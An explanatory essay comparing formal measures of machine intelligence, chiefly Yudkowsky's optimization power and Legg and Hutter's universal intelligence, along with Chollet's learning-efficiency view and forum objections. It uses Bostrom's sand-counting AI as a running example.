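# Measuring machine intelligence against a machine's own goals or across many goals

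## What does it mean to measure intelligence relative to a goal?

A measure of machine intelligence is a rule for scoring how capable an artificial system is. Ideally, it lets researchers compare very different systems with each other and with people. Most measures score success at goals, but they differ in which goals they count. Some count only what the machine itself prefers. Others average its performance over many goals set by someone else, or measure how efficiently it learns new skills. The same machine can score near the top on one measure and near the bottom on another.

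In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagined an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Suppose that someone builds it and that it is superb at its work. It designs better sieves, raises money for boats and corrects for the tide, but it ignores every request, such as to translate a letter or play chess. The machine is highly intelligent when measured against its own goal, but barely intelligent when measured against what people might ask of it, because it fails nearly every time. Two people who agree about everything the machine does can therefore disagree about its score if they measure it against different goals.

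The best-known definition in the field does not specify whose goals count. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed ten definitions, mostly by psychologists, into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." One of the ten, by the psychologist Robert Sternberg, refers to a person's own goals. He described intelligence as "skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain in your life", and added that one person may want good grades while another wants to be a good basketball player. The formal measure that Legg and Hutter then built works differently.

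### Agents, environments and goals

An *agent* is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its *environment* is whatever it acts on. Legg and Hutter illustrate both with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, and the environment is the system that tosses the coins and pays out. After each round the player observes how the coins landed and receives a reward of one dollar or zero.

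A *policy* is the rule by which an agent turns its history of observations into actions. "Always guess one" is a policy, and with fair coins no policy does better, because one head comes up half the time and zero and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. If each coin lands heads four times in five, two heads come up 64 percent of the time, so "two" is the best guess. A player who keeps a tally and changes the guess if the coins look biased is also following a single policy, because the rule covers every history the player might see. In their mathematics, Legg and Hutter treat the agent as just its policy, so two machines that behave identically get identical scores, whatever goes on inside them.

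A *reward function* gives each state or outcome a number, and the agent's task is to make that number as large as possible. A shop that pays its staff five dollars per sale has set up a simple reward function. A *preference ordering* only ranks outcomes from best to worst, without giving them numbers. For example, a diner might prefer soup to salad and salad to nothing, but this ranking doesn't show how much more the diner likes soup.

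In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment issues the reward, much as a trainer gives treats to a dog. In a narrow sense, the dog always has the same goal of getting more treats. In a broader sense, its goal is flexible, because the trainer can reward almost any trick. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent instead, but rejected the idea because it would limit each agent to one goal. The sand counter still qualifies as an agent in their framework, because any rule for choosing actions does, but its score doesn't measure how well it achieves its own goal.

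An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* as a means to something else. Bostrom gives the example of a tax return, which people rarely value for itself but file to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they do value. The sand counter's boats are also instrumental, and if it collected boats forever and never counted any sand, it would fail at its final goal. Bostrom notes that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its instrumental goals as it learns more, but usually has reason to keep its final goals as they are. The sand counter is a *fixed-goal agent*, one that pursues a single final goal whatever reward or instruction it receives.

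Words such as "prefer" and "want" need care when applied to machines. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) point out that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences, and give chess programs as an example. But not every regular behaviour amounts to a preference. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) observed that if a coin always comes up heads, it adds nothing to say that the coin wants to come up heads. Talk of preferences becomes useful when an observer cannot predict a system's individual steps but can predict where they will lead.

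### Three families of definitions

A *goal-indexed* definition scores an agent by how well it satisfies its own preferences. The main example is Yudkowsky's optimization power, which measures how unlikely it is that chance alone would produce an outcome the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved.

A *goal-averaged* definition scores an agent by its weighted average performance over many goals set from outside the agent. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is one such definition, and it averages over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate.

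The remaining family measures how efficiently a system learns. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains on new tasks relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses. He treats skill as only the output of intelligence. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent by his definition.

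"Goal-indexed" and "goal-averaged" are descriptive labels, since the literature has no settled terms for the contrast, and writers have often conflated the two ideas. Muehlhauser and Salamon quote Legg and Hutter's sentence and suggest calling it the "optimization power" concept of intelligence, which is Yudkowsky's term for his own measure. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky listed the same sentence among the definitions that come closest to his. The two ideas are close when stated informally, but the sand counter shows the difference, because its success by its own ranking is so far from its success at other people's goals.

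### Whose goal, which weights, what resources

Any definition that ties intelligence to success must specify whose goals count, how to weight them against each other, and whether to include the resources an agent uses.

An evaluator who scores an agent by its own goal must first know what that goal is, because any outcome is a success for a mind that wanted exactly that outcome. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking string, and asks how anyone could know that no mind wanted that string. One way to avoid the problem is to specify the goal. The online essay *Finding Goals in the World Model* starts from a given utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes according to how much an agent values them. It then measures how often the agent's policy earns more expected utility than a random policy would. The resulting score depends on both the agent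 and the utility function. The sand counter would score far lower if it were paired with a utility function for chess, even though the machine itself would be the same.

An evaluator who sets the goal doesn't have to infer the machine's own, but a low score becomes harder to interpret. Legg and Hutter describe the difficulty in tests on animals. An experimenter can't explain a task to a rat and rewards it with food instead, so it is hard to separate the rat's ability to solve the task from its ability to work out what the task is. A machine with a fixed goal may also score low because it understands the task but doesn't pursue it. Legg and Hutter briefly consider an agent that has no objective, or no desire to affect its environment, and reply that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That is a fair answer for a machine that does nothing, but a weaker one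 for the sand counter, whose abilities can be observed in its counting. Chollet assumes the motivation. In his framework, the scoring rule is part of the task, and the system's implicit aim is to become skilled at that task. He states that he does not try to model why the system should pursue this aim.

Anyone who averages performance across goals must decide how much weight to give each one. Ordinary intelligence tests already involve this choice, since one test may emphasise logical puzzles and another language, which affects the result. The problem is worse for machines. Legg and Hutter allow infinitely many environments, which cannot all have equal weight, so they give simpler environments more. But simplicity depends on the abstract computer used to measure it, which they call the reference machine. Hibbard (2008) showed that the choice of reference machine must be constrained for their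 measure to be unbiased. He also proved a "no free lunch" result for a version of the measure with finite machines. Such results mean, roughly, that no method beats any other when every possible problem counts equally. Ranking agents by an average therefore requires giving some problems more weight than others.

Chollet accepts this openly. He rejects the search for a single absolute scale, ties his measure to the range of tasks that matter to humans, and considers a human frame of reference both legitimate and necessary. Legg and Hutter want a measure that no particular species or culture has shaped. Hibbard's result shows that a formula can look neutral and still contain a choice, though it does not rule out the kind of measure they want.

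A goal-indexed definition avoids only part of the weighting problem by scoring a single goal. To judge how improbable an outcome is, an evaluator still has to decide which outcomes were possible and how likely each was by chance, and a reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* pressed Yudkowsky on this point. Yudkowsky's definition also requires breadth. He calls intelligence "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means an agent must pursue its preferences across many kinds of situation, and success in a single domain, however large, is not enough.

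Much of the disagreement over the sand counter comes from confusing the range of goals a machine has with the range of means it can use to reach them. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was narrow in both respects. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess had changed, Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but Deep Blue would have been useless without significant human intervention. The sand counter has only one goal, but it may use engineering, finance and negotiation to reach it.

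Natural selection has produced eyes and wings, yet few people would call it as intelligent as a human engineer. Yudkowsky's explanation is that it took an enormous amount of time. He argues that human engineers given the same 3.85 billion years and the same number of experiments would make overwhelmingly superior products. He therefore first suggested measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that simple division makes little sense, and proposed a production function instead, which describes how a system's output on a task varies with each of its inputs. Yudkowsky conceded that his division was "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which can rank one agent above another when it does better with the same resources but does not give either a score.

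In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that resources don't need separate treatment because Yudkowsky's measure already includes them. A machine with too little memory, or one that calculates for ever and never acts, achieves nothing and scores zero. This is true of machines that fail, but it doesn't account for the difference between two machines that both finish counting the sand, one in a week on a laptop and the other in ten years with a fleet of aircraft.

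Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't penalize computation or limit an agent's inner workings. As a result, no real computer could run the agent that would score highest. Chollet's measure does include penalties, mainly for knowledge and experience, because developers with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data can give a system any level of skill. That skill is then weak evidence of how well the system would handle something new.

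### Why the orthogonality thesis depends on the measure

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent with almost any degree of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. This assumes that an agent's level of intelligence can be measured without first looking at its goal.

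Whether a machine's intelligence is independent of its final goal depends on how intelligence is measured. If the measure is success at goals set from outside, a machine whose final goal is to count grains of sand scores near the bottom, however well it plans. Changing its final goal to "earn as much reward as possible" would raise its score even if its planning ability stayed the same, so intelligence and goals are not independent on this scale.

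Now suppose that the axis records success by the agent's own preferences. The sand counter can score as high as its abilities allow, but it is hard to compare with a machine that has a different goal, such as computing more decimal places of pi. Yudkowsky explains that average utility can't settle the comparison, because adding 3 to every number in a utility function, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves the preferences it describes unchanged. The size of the numbers therefore can't show which of two machines did better. He proposed optimization power partly to avoid this problem, since it replaces the agent's own numbers with the rarity of equally good outcomes.

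By intelligence, Bostrom means something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", a capacity that could serve any goal. He offers this as a rough description and had neither scale in mind. The description doesn't specify how to measure the capacity, so two people could accept it and still put the sand counter at different heights on the graph.

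## How does optimization power score an agent by its own preferences?

Optimization power scores the sand counter by how rarely chance alone would produce a result that the machine ranks at least as high as the one it achieved. The score doesn't depend on whether anyone else wants the sand counted.

Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) introduces the idea with a Toyota Corolla. The car contains roughly 10^29 atoms, and almost no other arrangement of them would be a vehicle. Even shuffling just the air conditioner's parts would nearly always break it. The designers therefore hit a tiny target. The Corolla is highly optimized but not optimal, since some arrangements of the same atoms would be faster or safer.

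### The procedure

The evaluator needs the agent's preference ordering and a *measure* on the possible outcomes, which gives each outcome a share of the whole so that the shares add up to one. If there are finitely many outcomes, the simplest choice is equal shares. The calculation then has four steps:

1. List the possible outcomes and their shares.
2. Take the outcome the agent achieved, and collect every outcome that the agent ranks at least as high, including that one.
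3. Add up the shares of the collected outcomes. The sum is the probability that a random draw would do at least as well.
4. Take the base-2 logarithm of this probability and reverse its sign. The result is the agent's optimization power in bits.

As a formula, where x is the outcome achieved and y is an outcome drawn at random according to the measure:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(the agent ranks y at least as high as x)

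Suppose the sand counter's year can end in eight equally likely ways, from no sand counted to a complete count. If it achieves the second-best result, two of the eight outcomes, or a quarter, are at least as good, so the machine scores 2 bits. A complete count scores 3 bits, and the worst result scores zero because every outcome is at least as good. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the result. A result that only one random draw in a million would match or beat scores log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, and one in a billion scores about 30.

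The formula uses only an agent's ranking of outcomes, so a machine that computes digits of pi and one that counts grains of sand both score 20 bits if each reaches a one-in-a-million outcome by its own ranking. The ranking must be consistent. Yudkowsky gives the example of three gene variants in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A process that cycles through them isn't moving up any ranking, so he doesn't count it as optimization.

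A low score is weak evidence of ability because a random process also scores above zero. It averages about 1.1 bits when picking among the eight outcomes, and about 1.4 bits with a very fine ranking. Even a score that chance would rarely match can be evidence against a capable agent. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* supposed that any real optimizer would reach at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then suggest that no optimizer was at work, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

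The logarithm also lets scores from unrelated problems be added together. If the sand counter achieves the best of eight outcomes on each of two unrelated beaches, it scores 3 bits on each and 6 bits in total, because it has achieved the best of 64 joint outcomes. Another reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* found this odd, since it implies that a puzzle-solving robot becomes more powerful by solving the same puzzle twice. The reader proposed distinguishing the pressure a machine exerts on one occasion from its power, which is the pressure it would exert on average.

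For most real problems, nobody can list the outcomes or compute their shares. Yudkowsky accepts this and treats the measure as an ideal that practical methods can approximate.

### The ceiling

An agent can't do better than its own favourite outcome, and this limits its score. Whatever the agent achieves, the outcomes ranked at least as high always include all those at the very top of its ranking. Their combined share is therefore the smallest that step 3 can produce, which gives:

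maximum OP = −log₂ (share of the top-ranked outcomes)

An agent that is equally content with half of all outcomes can score at most −log₂(1/2), or 1 bit. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* illustrated this with an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next flip. The AI would score slightly less than 1 bit even if it vaporised the coin and then built a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, to power a search of the universe in case it had been tricked.

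Optimization power lets an agent have any goal, but the agent's maximum score depends on how demanding its preferences are. Suppose one sand counter wants the exact number of grains, while a second is fully satisfied with any estimate that has the right number of digits. Far more outcomes satisfy the second machine, so its maximum score is lower, even if both plan equally well and the second produces the exact number anyway.

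The score also depends on the probability measure over outcomes. Suppose that, without the AI, a cheat with a weighted coin would get heads 999 times in 1,000. Preventing heads then has a default probability of one in a thousand, so the AI's maximum score rises to about 10 bits, even though its goal and abilities haven't changed.

### From power to intelligence

A reader called Nominull objected that if intelligence were the ability to shape the world, amputating a man's limbs would make him less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that it would make him less powerful. Optimization power is the ability to shape the world, whereas intelligence is the efficient use of time, computing, senses and limbs to do so. If the man still got his way without limbs, he would have to be very intelligent.

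Knowledge can increase power in the same way. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous, abandoned bank account. He can now get much more of what he wants than Einstein can, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

Yudkowsky measured intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. He contrasted this with a senior AI figure's proposal to estimate a system's intelligence from its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, which he thought counted resources in a system's favor when they should count against it. A reader named Tim Tyler pointed out that without some penalty for resource use, the best algorithm would usually be exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best.

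Dividing optimization power by the resources used can make the same method look less intelligent on harder problems. A blind search, which draws outcomes at random until one is good enough, needs about two tries on average to gain 1 bit and about a million to gain 20. That is half a bit per try for the easy target and 0.00002 bits per try for the hard one, so its score is about 25,000 times lower on the harder problem. A machine could also improve its ratio by stopping after its first easy gain. This helps explain why Hanson objected to simple division and why Yudkowsky retreated to ranking agents that use the same resources.

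Yudkowsky also mentioned the option of measuring how much earlier thinking it would take to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. This would give credit for a clever design, but he did not turn it into a formula.

Deciding which resources belong to the agent is also hard. In the same discussion, a reader described two identical computers buried on the Moon. Only one has enough energy nearby to get itself out, so the two can affect the future to very different degrees. An evaluator could treat them as equally powerful by counting the energy as part of the agent, but the reader then wondered how much of the universe to include. Dividing optimization power by resources requires a similar boundary.

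A narrow machine can also be very efficient, which is why Yudkowsky's definition requires optimization across domains. He compared a bee, which builds hives, and a beaver, which builds dams, with a person who watches both and builds a dam with a honeycomb structure. Muehlhauser and Salamon later added that the optimization must be "according to the agent's preferences". This keeps the definition goal-indexed, because the agent's own preferences still rank the outcomes in every domain. Optimization power has an exact formula, but intelligence does not, because the definition has no rule for counting domains or combining scores across them.

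In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), like Muehlhauser and Salamon, use "optimization power" for a goal-averaged idea, expected performance across a broad class of goals, including goals about the state of the world.

### Legg's objection

In the comments on *Optimization*, Legg argued that a target's relative size does not show how hard it is to find. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space is smooth and every slope leads towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or its structure is misleading.

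Another reader, Andy the Programmer, suggested converting hard spaces into easy ones and then comparing the targets. Legg replied that one can always list the points in order of desirability and pick the first. But he pointed out that whoever makes the list has already solved the problem, which means the converted problem no longer tests the optimizer.

Yudkowsky answered that Legg was mixing up two levels, the programmers and the program. Deep Blue's programmers put in a fixed amount of work, after which they could win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. A superhumanly skilled programmer might find writing Deep Blue as simple as computing a well-known number sequence, but the program would play chess just as well. He thought Deep Blue should be compared with Kasparov, and that Deep Blue was the more powerful optimizer. He conceded that an evaluator could give obvious solutions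 a larger share of the measure, but said that this would make the result depend on the evaluator's own intelligence.

Legg said that little of this was new to him and that his objection still stood. Yudkowsky then distinguished the mental effort a problem seems to require, the optimization power exerted in solving it, and the intelligence used to solve it. He added that what counts as trivial depends on how intelligent the solver already is.

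Phil Goetz's simple test case was to find the point closest to zero. With two whole-number coordinates that each take 1,000 values, finding the right point among a million is worth about 20 bits. With ten such coordinates, there are 10^30 points and the score rises to about 100 bits. A program that moves each coordinate towards zero, one step at a time, needs at most a few thousand steps even in the larger space. In his last comment, Legg pointed out that Yudkowsky had offered bits as a measure of the power of a mind. A very simple program on modest hardware could get a very high score on problems like this one, and no one would reasonably call it a powerful mind. Yudkowsky did not respond to this in the thread.

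His distinction makes the measure coherent. Bits record how unlikely a result would be by chance, and an unlikely result can still be easy to reach, just as a lock with a million combinations is easy to open for someone who knows the right one. But the distinction doesn't justify describing bits as the power of a mind, which was Legg's point in his last comment. Dividing by resources makes this problem worse, because a program that gains 100 bits in a few thousand steps is so efficient that the ratio would make it look highly intelligent. Only the requirement to work across domains excludes such a program, and that requirement has no formula.

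A month after *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader called Toby made a similar argument using two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. In the first, all the bits must be the same, so only two outputs qualify and success is worth 9,999,999 bits of optimization power. In the second, the output must make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. Far more outputs qualify, so success is worth fewer bits. Yet the first task takes only a few lines of code, and the second is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task really would be harder for a mind that could only submit random attempts to a black box. That is true, but it makes blind guessing the standard of difficulty, and a capable machine differs from a blind guesser in how it uses the structure of a problem.

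Another reader of *Measuring Optimization Power*, David, suggested scoring optimizers over a whole class of landscapes. A program that only climbs the nearest hill would do well on a landscape with one peak but get stuck on a mountain range, so a program that can find the highest peak would average a higher score. This would answer much of Legg's objection. But the evaluator would have to choose and weight the landscapes, the same difficulty that goal-averaged definitions face.

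### Rarity and value

In *How to measure optimisation power*, Stuart Armstrong objected in 2012 that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, but not how good it is. He wrote that an AI would not be one to fear if its solution were ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human solution but only slightly better.

One reply was that the measure is right to separate the two, because if the best available solution is barely better than the ordinary one, the problem limits the result rather than the AI. Another commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* gave a numerical example. Suppose solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. An agent needs only 1 bit of optimization power to reach that half, and another 100 bits can add no more than 0.01.

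This defence works if the aim is to measure how far up its ranking an agent has climbed. But Armstrong was interested in how much difference a machine might make, and a ranking doesn't contain that information. Another commenter noted that an investor who wants to maximise money and one who wants to maximise the logarithm of money rank definite outcomes identically. The measure therefore gives them the same score for any definite result, even though their different preferences about risk can lead them to disagree about a gamble.

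### What would have happened anyway

The formula gives a definite number only once the evaluator has chosen a measure on outcomes. *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, a post from November 2012, described Yudkowsky's account as informal and considered mathematical versions of it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, published in 2023 by Matt MacDermott and a co-author, uses a *default distribution*, which represents the evaluator's beliefs about what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. A score of 2 bits then means that the chance of doing this well by default was one in four.

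The choice of distribution can change a score greatly. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined someone who is perfectly happy watching television at home. Very few arrangements of the person's surroundings contain a sofa and a working television, so if every arrangement is weighted equally, the viewer scores many bits. If the default is an evening watching television at home, the viewer scores almost nothing. The default distribution gives the more sensible answer here, but only because the evaluator already knew what was likely to happen.

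The same commenter argued that finding the right default distribution is basically the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a good default distribution must reflect this. Armstrong had raised a related difficulty in 2012. A complete description of an outcome includes the agent itself, so the evaluator has to decide what would count as the same outcome without the agent. If the sand counter has covered an island with sieves and conveyor belts, it isn't clear what the same island would look like without the sand counter.

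A reader called Garrett doubted that optimization should depend on beliefs at all, since someone who fully understands an algorithm knows where it will end up and so isn't surprised when it succeeds. Another commenter replied that what matters is how surprising the outcome would be to an observer who assumed no optimizer was present. This answers Garrett's point about surprise, because understanding the sand counter doesn't make a complete count any likelier without it. But the score still depends on the observer's beliefs about what would happen without the optimizer.

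### When results are uncertain

An agent usually chooses actions without knowing exactly what will follow. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* extends Yudkowsky's measure to this case by defining the power of an action as the average number of bits across its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the action makes each one.

This can conflict with the agent's own preferences. Suppose, with the same eight equally likely outcomes, that one action guarantees the second-best, which scores 2 bits. Another action gives an even chance of the best outcome, which scores 3 bits, or the worst, which scores none, so it averages 1.5 bits. If the agent values the best outcome a trillion times more than the second-best, it will prefer the gamble, even though choosing it lowers its score. Armstrong identified this kind of problem in 2012. An agent needs a utility function to rank gambles between outcomes,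 because a ranking of the outcomes alone doesn't determine how it should rank the gambles.

MacDermott and his co-author therefore tried to build utility into the measure. Shifting or rescaling all the utilities doesn't change the agent's preferences, so it shouldn't change the score. One of their attempts subtracts the utility of the worst possible outcome from every utility. It then calculates what fraction of the resulting default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved.

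This proposal passes that test but has another flaw. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 5 and 10. The best one contributes two thirds of the expected utility above the minimum. If we add an impossible outcome with a utility of −90, the best outcome's fraction falls to about 35 percent, although nothing about the agent or its prospects has changed. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* rejects the proposal because it is so sensitive to the worst outcome on the list.

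The post also examines an approach by the researcher John Wentworth, who showed how to convert a utility function into a probability distribution that makes outcomes with higher utility more probable. An agent that maximises expected utility then also minimises the average number of bits needed to describe outcomes with a code based on that distribution. This could express optimization in bits, but the number of bits depends on an arbitrary choice of units. A difference of one bit corresponds to a difference of one unit of utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the difference in bits between any two actions.

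A follow-up post to these proposals, by the same authors, sets out formal requirements for a measure and proves that no measure can meet them all. *Defining optimization*, an undated research page, reports that there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

### Comparing policies

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, avoids several of these problems by comparing policies instead of outcomes. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, which compares a policy with random ones by a given utility function, relies on her approach. As a formula:

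score = −log₂ P(a random policy earns at least as much expected utility as the agent's policy)

If one random policy in 1,000 does at least as well as the agent's, the agent scores about 10 bits. Shifting or rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the same policies still do at least as well. Luck in a single run doesn't change it either, because the score depends on expected utility. An agent no longer lowers its score by taking a gamble it rightly prefers.

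Kosoy's approach also makes the maximum score depend on how rare the best policies are. A policy that leaves the coin alone avoids heads half the time, while one that vaporises it avoids heads for certain. If very few random policies guarantee that result, the coin-vaporising AI can score far more than 1 bit. An agent whose goal almost any behaviour would satisfy must still score close to zero.

Yudkowsky had outlined a similar idea in *Optimization*. He wrote that when results are uncertain, an evaluator needs a utility function and can then count how many possible plans have expected utility equal to or greater than that of the agent's plan. He warned that this will underestimate an agent that understands the world better than the evaluator does. The main sign of such an underestimate would be that the agent regularly achieves more than the evaluator predicted.

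The evaluator must also decide how to draw the random policies. One option is to generate random computer programs, with short programs more likely than long ones. An agent's score then can't exceed the length in bits of the shortest program that does at least as well. This largely answers Legg's objection. A program that prints ten million identical bits is very short, so an agent can no longer score millions of bits by succeeding at Toby's first task.

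But an exhaustive search can also be a short program. If the random programs have no time limit, one that tries every possibility can match the best agent, and its short length then limits that agent's score. To prevent this, the evaluator has to limit computing time, and so has to consider resources again. The evaluator also has to choose a programming language, because a program's length depends on it, much as Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine.

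## How does universal intelligence average over goals?

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They built universal intelligence, their goal-averaged measure, by expressing each part of that definition mathematically.

### From the sentence to the formula

In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent then acts. A simple environment might send "cold" with a reward of 0, "hot" with 0.3 and "warm" with 1. The agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history. The environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter allow the agent to be a person pushing buttons on a keyboard.

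"Ability to achieve" is measured as expected total reward, but the total depends on when the evaluator stops counting. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second has 36, but the second moves ahead after 640. The standard remedy is discounting, which shrinks each reward by a fixed factor for every cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter rejected any such limit because, for any limit, some task requires planning further ahead. Instead, they allow only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, written V(π, μ), therefore lies between 0 and 1.

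The "wide range of environments" becomes the set E of all computable environments that satisfy this limit. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities, even if nobody can predict what it will do. A fair coin qualifies because a program can calculate that heads has probability one half.

Legg and Hutter combine the results from all these environments using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The measure gives simple environments more weight to favour agents that expect simple patterns.

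Simplicity here means low *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a random string of the same length almost certainly has no short program. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K(μ)). The universal intelligence of agent π, written Υ(π), is then:

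Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

In a toy version with three environments whose complexities are 1, 2 and 3 bits, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earns 1 in the most complex environment and nothing in the others scores 0.125. A generalist that earns 0.6 in each of the two simpler environments and 0.2 in the most complex one scores 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.025, or 0.475.

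Legg and Hutter state explicitly that their weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An environment can have an intricate structure and still be easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg later objected that optimization power measures rarity, which is not the same as difficulty.

### Where the goals are

The formula has no symbol for a goal, but each environment contains one in its rule for giving rewards, so averaging over environments also averages over goals. If the coin-guessing game rewarded wrong guesses instead of right ones, the coins would fall exactly as before, but the game would be a different environment with its own term in the sum. Another version could reward the guess "zero" however the coins land. The sum includes every computable world combined with every computable way of giving rewards in it, up to the limit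 of 1.

Weighting environments by the length of their shortest programs also determines how much each goal counts, without anyone choosing the weights one by one, because each program must specify both how the world behaves and what earns a reward. If one goal takes 20 bits more to describe than another in the same world, it gets roughly a millionth of the weight. A rule that rewards correct guesses is short, while one that rewards an accurate count of the sand on Boracay needs a description of the island, so its weight is tiny but never zero.

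Legg and Hutter concede that placing the reward in the environment is a simplification. The physical universe doesn't assign rewards to particular agents, and when a person touches something hot, the pain arises inside the person. But if an agent fully controlled its own rewards, the perfect agent would give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. They considered it sufficient for their purposes to fold this system into the environment. In either case, the goal comes from outside the agent, and an agent that ignores the reward signal receives only the reward its behaviour happens to produce.

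### Which agents score high

No program can calculate K(μ) for every environment, so nobody can compute an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter instead compare a series of agents by the regularities each could exploit.

An agent that acts at random scores lowest, at least among agents that are not trying to do badly. Some environments reward it anyway, but it misses even the simplest patterns. Deep Blue also scores very low. It does extremely well in the chess environment, but that is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing useful in the others.

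A very basic learner scores higher than both. It keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the highest average, and otherwise it picks at random. This method can use some structure in almost every environment, and that breadth alone gives the learner a higher score than a chess champion.

The basic learner doesn't record its own last action. If an environment rewards the agent only when its action differs from its previous one, the best policy is to alternate between actions, but the basic learner can't discover this. A version that records the last two cycles can, and since it can also learn everything the basic learner can, it should score higher overall.

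Both learners are still short-sighted. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small reward each cycle, while climbing gives none but leads to a large reward on the way down. Over two cycles, climbing and sliding gives more than five times as much reward as resting. An agent that maximises only its next reward stays at the bottom, apart from occasional random climbs, while one that maximises the sum of its next two expected rewards climbs.

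AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score on this scale. It starts by giving every computable environment μ a probability proportional to its weight, 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it updates these probabilities, lowering those of environments that predicted the observation badly. It then considers every possible future, weights each by its probability, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed and there are too many possible futures to consider.

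AIXI ranks first because of how the measure was built. Legg and Hutter derived it from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's initial beliefs about which environment it faces match the weights the evaluator uses to score it, so no other agent can score higher.

No one knows where humans fall on this scale. They should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people might score no higher than some learning algorithms.

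### Why the weights cannot be equal

Equal weights do not work for infinitely many environments, because the total is infinite if each weight is positive and zero if each weight is zero.

Equal weights are possible over a finite set of environments, but they can make the measure useless. Suppose each environment lasts one step and offers two actions, each with a reward of 0 or 1. There are four such environments, which reward both actions, neither, only the first, or only the second. Each action gets a reward of 1 in two of the four, so every policy averages 0.5.

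*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) extended this reasoning to longer interactions. Hibbard considered finite environments that never return to the same state. For each environment that gives a reward of 1 at a given point, there is another that is identical except that it gives 0 there. The agent behaves the same way in both until it reaches that point, and it can't use what it learns there because that state never recurs. Every agent therefore gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. With these weights, the past carries no information about the future, so learning doesn't help. Hibbard argued that the physical universe never repeats a state either, given the second law of thermodynamics and his assumption that an irreversible process is always under way somewhere.

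His proof adapts David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, which critics had already used to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem assumes equal weights, which their measure doesn't use. They acknowledged that a more general theorem might limit how well computable agents can do, but knew of none. Their reply answers the objection, but every ranking still depends on the choice of weights.

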